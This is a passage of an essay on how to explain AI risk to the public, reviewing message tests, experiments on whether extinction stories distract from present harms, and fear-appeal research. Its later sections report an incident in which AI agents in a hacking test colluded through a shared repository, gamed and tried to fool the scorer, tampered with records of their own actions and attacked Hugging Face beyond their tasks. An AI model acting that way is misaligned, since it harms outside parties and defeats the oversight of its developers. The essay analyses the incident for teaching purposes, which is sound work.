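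None of this evidence directly measures the forecasting accuracy of the two groups in the collaboration. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited the worried participants separately from the tournament, and Todd grouped people by occupation, not by their views on the risk. Within the tournament, the institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term dangers.

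Faster progress also matters less to the dispute than one might expect, because few of the questions about AI's abilities were strong cruxes. One was whether AI would solve novel math problems by 2030. The skeptics thought this more likely than the worried group did (20% against 10%), and the median skeptic said that if it happened, their estimate of catastrophe would rise only from 0.10% to 0.12%. AI has since solved famous open problems, but by the skeptics' account this should hardly affect their view of extinction risk.

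If capable AI arrives earlier than expected, some skeptics should change their forecasts more than others. One of them, James, said his view would be substantially different if the question were about the 22nd century or later, because AI would then have had time to become very capable, go wrong and overcome human resistance. If capable AI arrives decades earlier than he expected, some of the danger he placed after 2100 moves into this century. Skeptics who rely on the difficulty of killing everyone, or on people's ability to keep control, have much less reason to change their forecasts.

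## Opening with extinction, everyday harms or a real incident

The skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project read essays and argued with experts for weeks. Most newcomers get far less, perhaps a headline or a two-minute conversation, so the opening example may be all they remember. Campaigners and researchers have compared several openings, including job losses, harm to children, human extinction and a real hacking incident. They measured which messages people preferred, how risky people thought AI was and which policies they supported, but none of them asked people to explain the alignment problem.

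### Choosing among 18 messages

In October 2025, the Seismic Foundation and its partners tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*). They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

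They used a method called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages chosen at random from the 18, and the person had to pick the most and least compelling. On average, each person saw each message about three times, alongside different alternatives.

The simplest way to score such a test is to add a point each time someone picks a message as best and subtract one each time someone picks it as worst. If people see a message 3,500 times, pick it as best 1,200 times and pick it as worst 500 times, its net score is 700, or 20% of its appearances. Asking people to pick the best and worst messages is more informative than asking them to rate each one separately, because many would rate every message as very important.

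Jobs and children ranked first and second as themes, and the three messages about children had the most consistent scores. Existential risk came last overall. It ranked last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract calls it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics".

The ranking shows which themes people prefer, but not how willing they would be to sign a petition after reading any of the 18 messages. A low score also doesn't mean that people disbelieve the message. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. In Seismic's own survey of five countries, 57% were concerned about jobs and 60% about relationships. When people don't have to choose, the three worries are about equally common.

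Each theme had three messages, so one poor message can also drag down a theme's average. Mental health scored badly largely because of a single message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average was zero, because people picked the other two messages as best about as often as they picked them as worst. The existential risk messages might also have done better with different wording.

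It is also unclear whether the winning theme would lead to action. In Seismic's focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected their own prospects to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. In Cross Tabs' *Say What You're For, with Anat Shenker-Osorio* (2025), the messaging strategist argues more broadly that MaxDiff and most other political message tests don't reflect how people encounter campaigns, where few see four slogans side by side and pick a favorite.

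### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

Some critics, like Mitchell in the Toronto debate, argue that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. A *Nature* editorial called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive and asked for serious discussion of actual risks instead. *Big bang, low bar*, which quotes the editorial, disagrees with these critics.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

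Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to read five headlines with short introductions about catastrophic risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in a consistent *New York Times* style. Participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were in the next ten years and how much they would matter.

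Headlines about catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of immediate harms didn't fall consistently:

| Rating of immediate harms | Effect of the catastrophe headlines | Holds up after correcting for the number of tests? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability, first experiment (1–5) | +0.18 | Yes |
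| Capability, third experiment (1–5) | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood, second experiment (1–10) | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood, third experiment (1–10) | +0.07 | No |
| Impact, second experiment (1–10) | -0.42 | Just short |
| Impact, third experiment (1–10) | +0.11 | No |

The fall in the second experiment is the only sign of distraction, and it didn't recur in the larger third experiment. This is good evidence that reading a few headlines about extinction doesn't make people dismiss bias or job losses. But the experiments don't show whether extinction stories crowd out other subjects in newspapers or legislatures, because space and time there are limited, while people can rate two dangers highly at once.

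In a comment quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan writes that he was wrong about the distraction argument. He says that groups working on AI safety and on AI ethics have often benefited from each other's efforts, despite being unwilling to work together.

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi concludes that people are "much more worried" about present risks than about future catastrophes. The ratings support a narrower conclusion because they measured people's beliefs about the risks, not how worried they were. People thought present harms were more likely than future catastrophes, but that both would matter about equally if they happened.

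A commenter on *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* asked whether stories about everyday harms reduce concern about extinction. This matters more for teaching than the reverse, but the conclusion about distraction covers only whether stories about extinction reduce concern about everyday harms. Hoes and Gilardi had a group that read only about immediate harms, and they have published their data, so someone could check.

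### Does it matter if an AI "thinks"?

Some critics argue that phrases such as "the model thinks" lead people to misjudge what AI is. If they are right, a teacher who says a system "wants" to avoid shutdown may encourage newcomers to picture a person.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues gave 718 Americans seven or eight pages to read about either language models or recommendation systems. Some read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, everyone answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, how well safety testing works and whether AI is good for society.

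The choice of language made little or no difference. When Hou and colleagues combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favored no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes, including loss of control, and was inconclusive on the other. This should reassure teachers who find it awkward to avoid words like "goal". But each participant read only one version in one sitting, and years of hearing that chatbots "think" could have a larger effect. The survey also didn't cover whether AI has feelings or why it might do harm, so it could have missed readers who came away picturing AI as a person.

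Another 97 people read warnings about catastrophe, including a comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. Afterward they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and trusted safety testing less. The results were inconclusive on whether their views changed about the possibility of people losing control of AI. There was no control group for these readers, and the questions about losing control of AI differed before and after, which makes a change harder to detect. Still, the warnings may have made AI seem worse in general without conveying the specific danger.

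Hou and colleagues also tested reading comprehension, which is rare in this research, but only to exclude people who hadn't read carefully. Participants had to answer at least seven of nine questions correctly, and about 9% of the original 900 scored lower.

### Fear and something to do about it

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why extinction messages fail. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The researchers admit having no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to messages about AI.

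Research on fear appeals, messages that persuade by emphasizing a danger, casts doubt on the first reason. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totaling 27,372 people. On average, fear appeals shifted attitudes, intentions and behavior by 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction. If responses follow a bell curve, the average person who saw a fear appeal was more persuaded than about 61% of the comparison group. The paper found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

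Of the 248 studies, 89 used messages that mentioned death. Terror management theory, which Trippenbach and colleagues rely on, predicts that mentioning death should help in some cases and hurt in others, depending partly on whether the recommended behavior boosts self-esteem. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three predictions, and the data supported none of them. None was exactly the claim that people dismiss messages about extinction, but Hoes and Gilardi's participants didn't dismiss such messages, since the headlines made a catastrophe seem more possible to them.

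Fear appeals worked better when they included an efficacy statement, which assures people that they can do what the message recommends or that doing it will help. For example, a message about breast cancer might add that screening is quick and catches many tumors early. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* summarizes a theory that people who feel threatened but see no useful response may try to reduce their fear instead of the danger, by avoiding the message or playing down the threat. Tannenbaum and colleagues found support for only a mild version of this theory, because messages without efficacy statements had weaker effects but didn't backfire.

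An honest efficacy statement about AI is hard to write. A newcomer can email a representative, but nobody knows how much that would reduce the risk. In health research the recommended action is usually a good idea, whereas informed people disagree about whether to pause AI development, regulate it or leave it alone. A teacher can at least explain what researchers are trying, such as ways to train systems that accept being turned off. An accurate account would include this work anyway, and hearing about it may keep a frightened newcomer listening.

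Fear also changes opinions more easily than behavior. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, includes only one study that measured behavior. That study found that adding a fear appeal to a flipchart did not change how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

### A break-in that made the danger plausible

In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women. Participants used dials to record their reactions as they listened to a script about AI risk. The script began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved to catastrophic risks and ended with proposals for regulation.

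In the first round of dial tests, Engagious argued for taking catastrophe seriously by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives didn't, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). Expert opinion had also been the weakest argument in the AI Impacts polls. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, many were horrified, and they no longer saw talk of catastrophic risks as fearmongering.

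METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best outside account of what happened. OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which AI agents try to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through a shared software repository, and many looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also check how they obtained it, so they tried to fool the scorer and tamper with records of their own actions. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked, even though they recognized that this was outside their assigned tasks.

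The incident supports several steps in the alignment arguments. The agents pursued a passing score in ways their developers didn't want, and they sought information and access because these would help them get it. They didn't need hatred or a wish to rule to behave this way. The incident is also the kind of real example that skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project had wanted.

The incident is weaker evidence about a takeover. In the LessWrong comments on *Brief independent investigation*, one person pointed out that the test told the agents to hack and that 30% to 40% of its target programs were impossible to exploit as intended, which practically encourages cheating. Another commenter praised an agent that called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the main model involved was a prototype that the company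 hadn't intended to release and deactivated afterward.

Commenters also questioned how independent the investigation was. It covered only July 7 to 13, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR states that, apart from any removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions.

Engagious summarizes the incident as a model escaping its "sandbox", hacking others and "engaging in deception", which a listener would probably take to mean lying to people. But Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title as METR's report, writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Most of the trickery was aimed at the scorer. A teacher who leaves this out makes the story more frightening and omits its most instructive part.

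The focus groups are also weak evidence that the story caused the change. Focus groups are small, and Engagious gives neither the number of participants nor their scores. It didn't randomly assign people to the two scripts, and the scripts differed in more than the story. The second script acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanizing. Either of these changes could also have made listeners more receptive.

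In the second round, people brought up *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *I, Robot*, which is a warning for teachers. The script's mention of Hollywood may have prompted this, but some people may have fitted the incident into the film-villain story they already knew and found catastrophe more plausible for the wrong reason.

The script ended with proposals, including a requirement that companies have a "kill switch" for a crisis. This gives frightened people something to support, as researchers who study fear appeals recommend. It could also leave them thinking that an off switch solves the problem. Participants in the first round had supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so their support is weak evidence of what they understood.

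### Should people hear the main claim directly?

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to start with everyday harms. They argue that politicians will act only if voters care, and that voters care most about dangers close to home. Public anger about chatbots and teenage suicide, for example, could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, which would also help against catastrophic risks. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into a broad environmental agenda. They concede that lawmakers might stop at age limits for chatbots.

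Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reject the strategy of avoiding talk of extinction. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares gives their four reasons. Hiding one's main concern is dishonest, and people tend to notice. It is also probably unnecessary, because officials often respond well to frank conversation. Measures against deepfakes or even bioterrorism won't stop companies from building superintelligence. And there may not be time to lead people gradually from familiar problems to the main one.

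The honesty argument is strong against someone who campaigns about jobs but privately cares only about extinction, because listeners who discover the real motive may distrust everything else they heard. It doesn't apply to someone who worries about both, or who explains at the start how the two subjects are connected. Trippenbach and colleagues don't ask anyone to lie, but they say that warnings of mortal danger moved them and recommend that campaigners open with something else.

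Neither side has tested its strategy. Soares's evidence comes from his own meetings, including a dinner at which an elected official was more worried about superintelligence than the guests who had raised the risk of terrorism. Officials who accept such invitations are probably more interested than most. The audience at Soares's Harvard talk also became more worried, but nearly all of them were already concerned when they arrived. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that much of the population "may be constitutionally incapable" of engaging with existential risk, but a low ranking among messages can't support that claim. Their test also took place nine months before the Hugging Face incident.

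Anyone who states the claim directly still has to get it right. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI ethics if someone builds it will we all die* recounts that the book's claim is about what happens if someone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques. Someone who hears only "AI will kill everyone" may think it is about today's chatbots. The claim is also disputed. A review in Lawfare calls it unproven because it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity and what happens before anyone builds a superhuman system. Soares's case for honesty gives worried teachers equally good reason to share their own conclusion and to mention that informed people reject it.

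### What would the listener think the problem is?

Since none of these studies asked people to explain the alignment problem, the answers below are guesses.

| Opening | What a listener might think the problem is | What the teacher still has to explain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jobs | Employers will replace people with AI | Why an AI might not do what its developers intend |
| Children | Companies sell chatbots that harm teenagers | How a harmful goal can arise without anyone choosing it |
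| Extinction | A powerful machine will kill everyone | Why it would do so without hatred, and which steps people dispute |
| Warnings from company leaders | Something that important people fear | The whole argument |
| The Hugging Face break-in | AI agents may cheat and cause harm to get a good score | How this could lead to a loss of human control, and why it might not |

Job losses are the most popular opening, but probably the least useful for teaching alignment. An AI that does an accountant's work exactly as the employer wants is aligned with the employer, even though it puts the accountant out of work. Someone who learned about AI risk this way could reasonably conclude that the solution is retraining or a tax on automation.

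A teacher can use an example of harm to children to introduce alignment by asking what caused the harm. Suppose developers want a chatbot to help lonely teenagers but train it on users' ratings, and it learns to flatter them and keep them talking. This is an alignment problem because the chatbot has learned a goal its developers didn't intend. If the company wanted teenagers to keep talking all along, the chatbot is doing what its makers intended and the fault lies with the company's goal, though the two cases could look identical in a news report.

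The break-in needs the least extra explanation, because the agents' goal, their methods and the absence of malice are all part of the story. A teacher could tell it like this:

> In July 2026, OpenAI gave AI agents a hacking test that included some impossible tasks. Many agents looked for a way to cheat. They began exchanging messages, and about 700 of them attacked another company, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Nobody had told them to attack the company, and they didn't need to hate anyone to do it. Some researchers fear that a far more capable system could cause a catastrophe in a similar way, by doing whatever helps it reach a goal its developers never intended. Others reply that the agents had been told to hack in this test, that they were pursuing a passing score rather than power, and that OpenAI could still turn the model off.

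The teacher could then ask why the agents attacked the other company. Learners who answer that the agents had turned against humanity have mistaken the incident for a film plot, however worried they are. Those who understand that the agents were trying to find out how to pass the test are ready to discuss whether a more capable system would do something worse.
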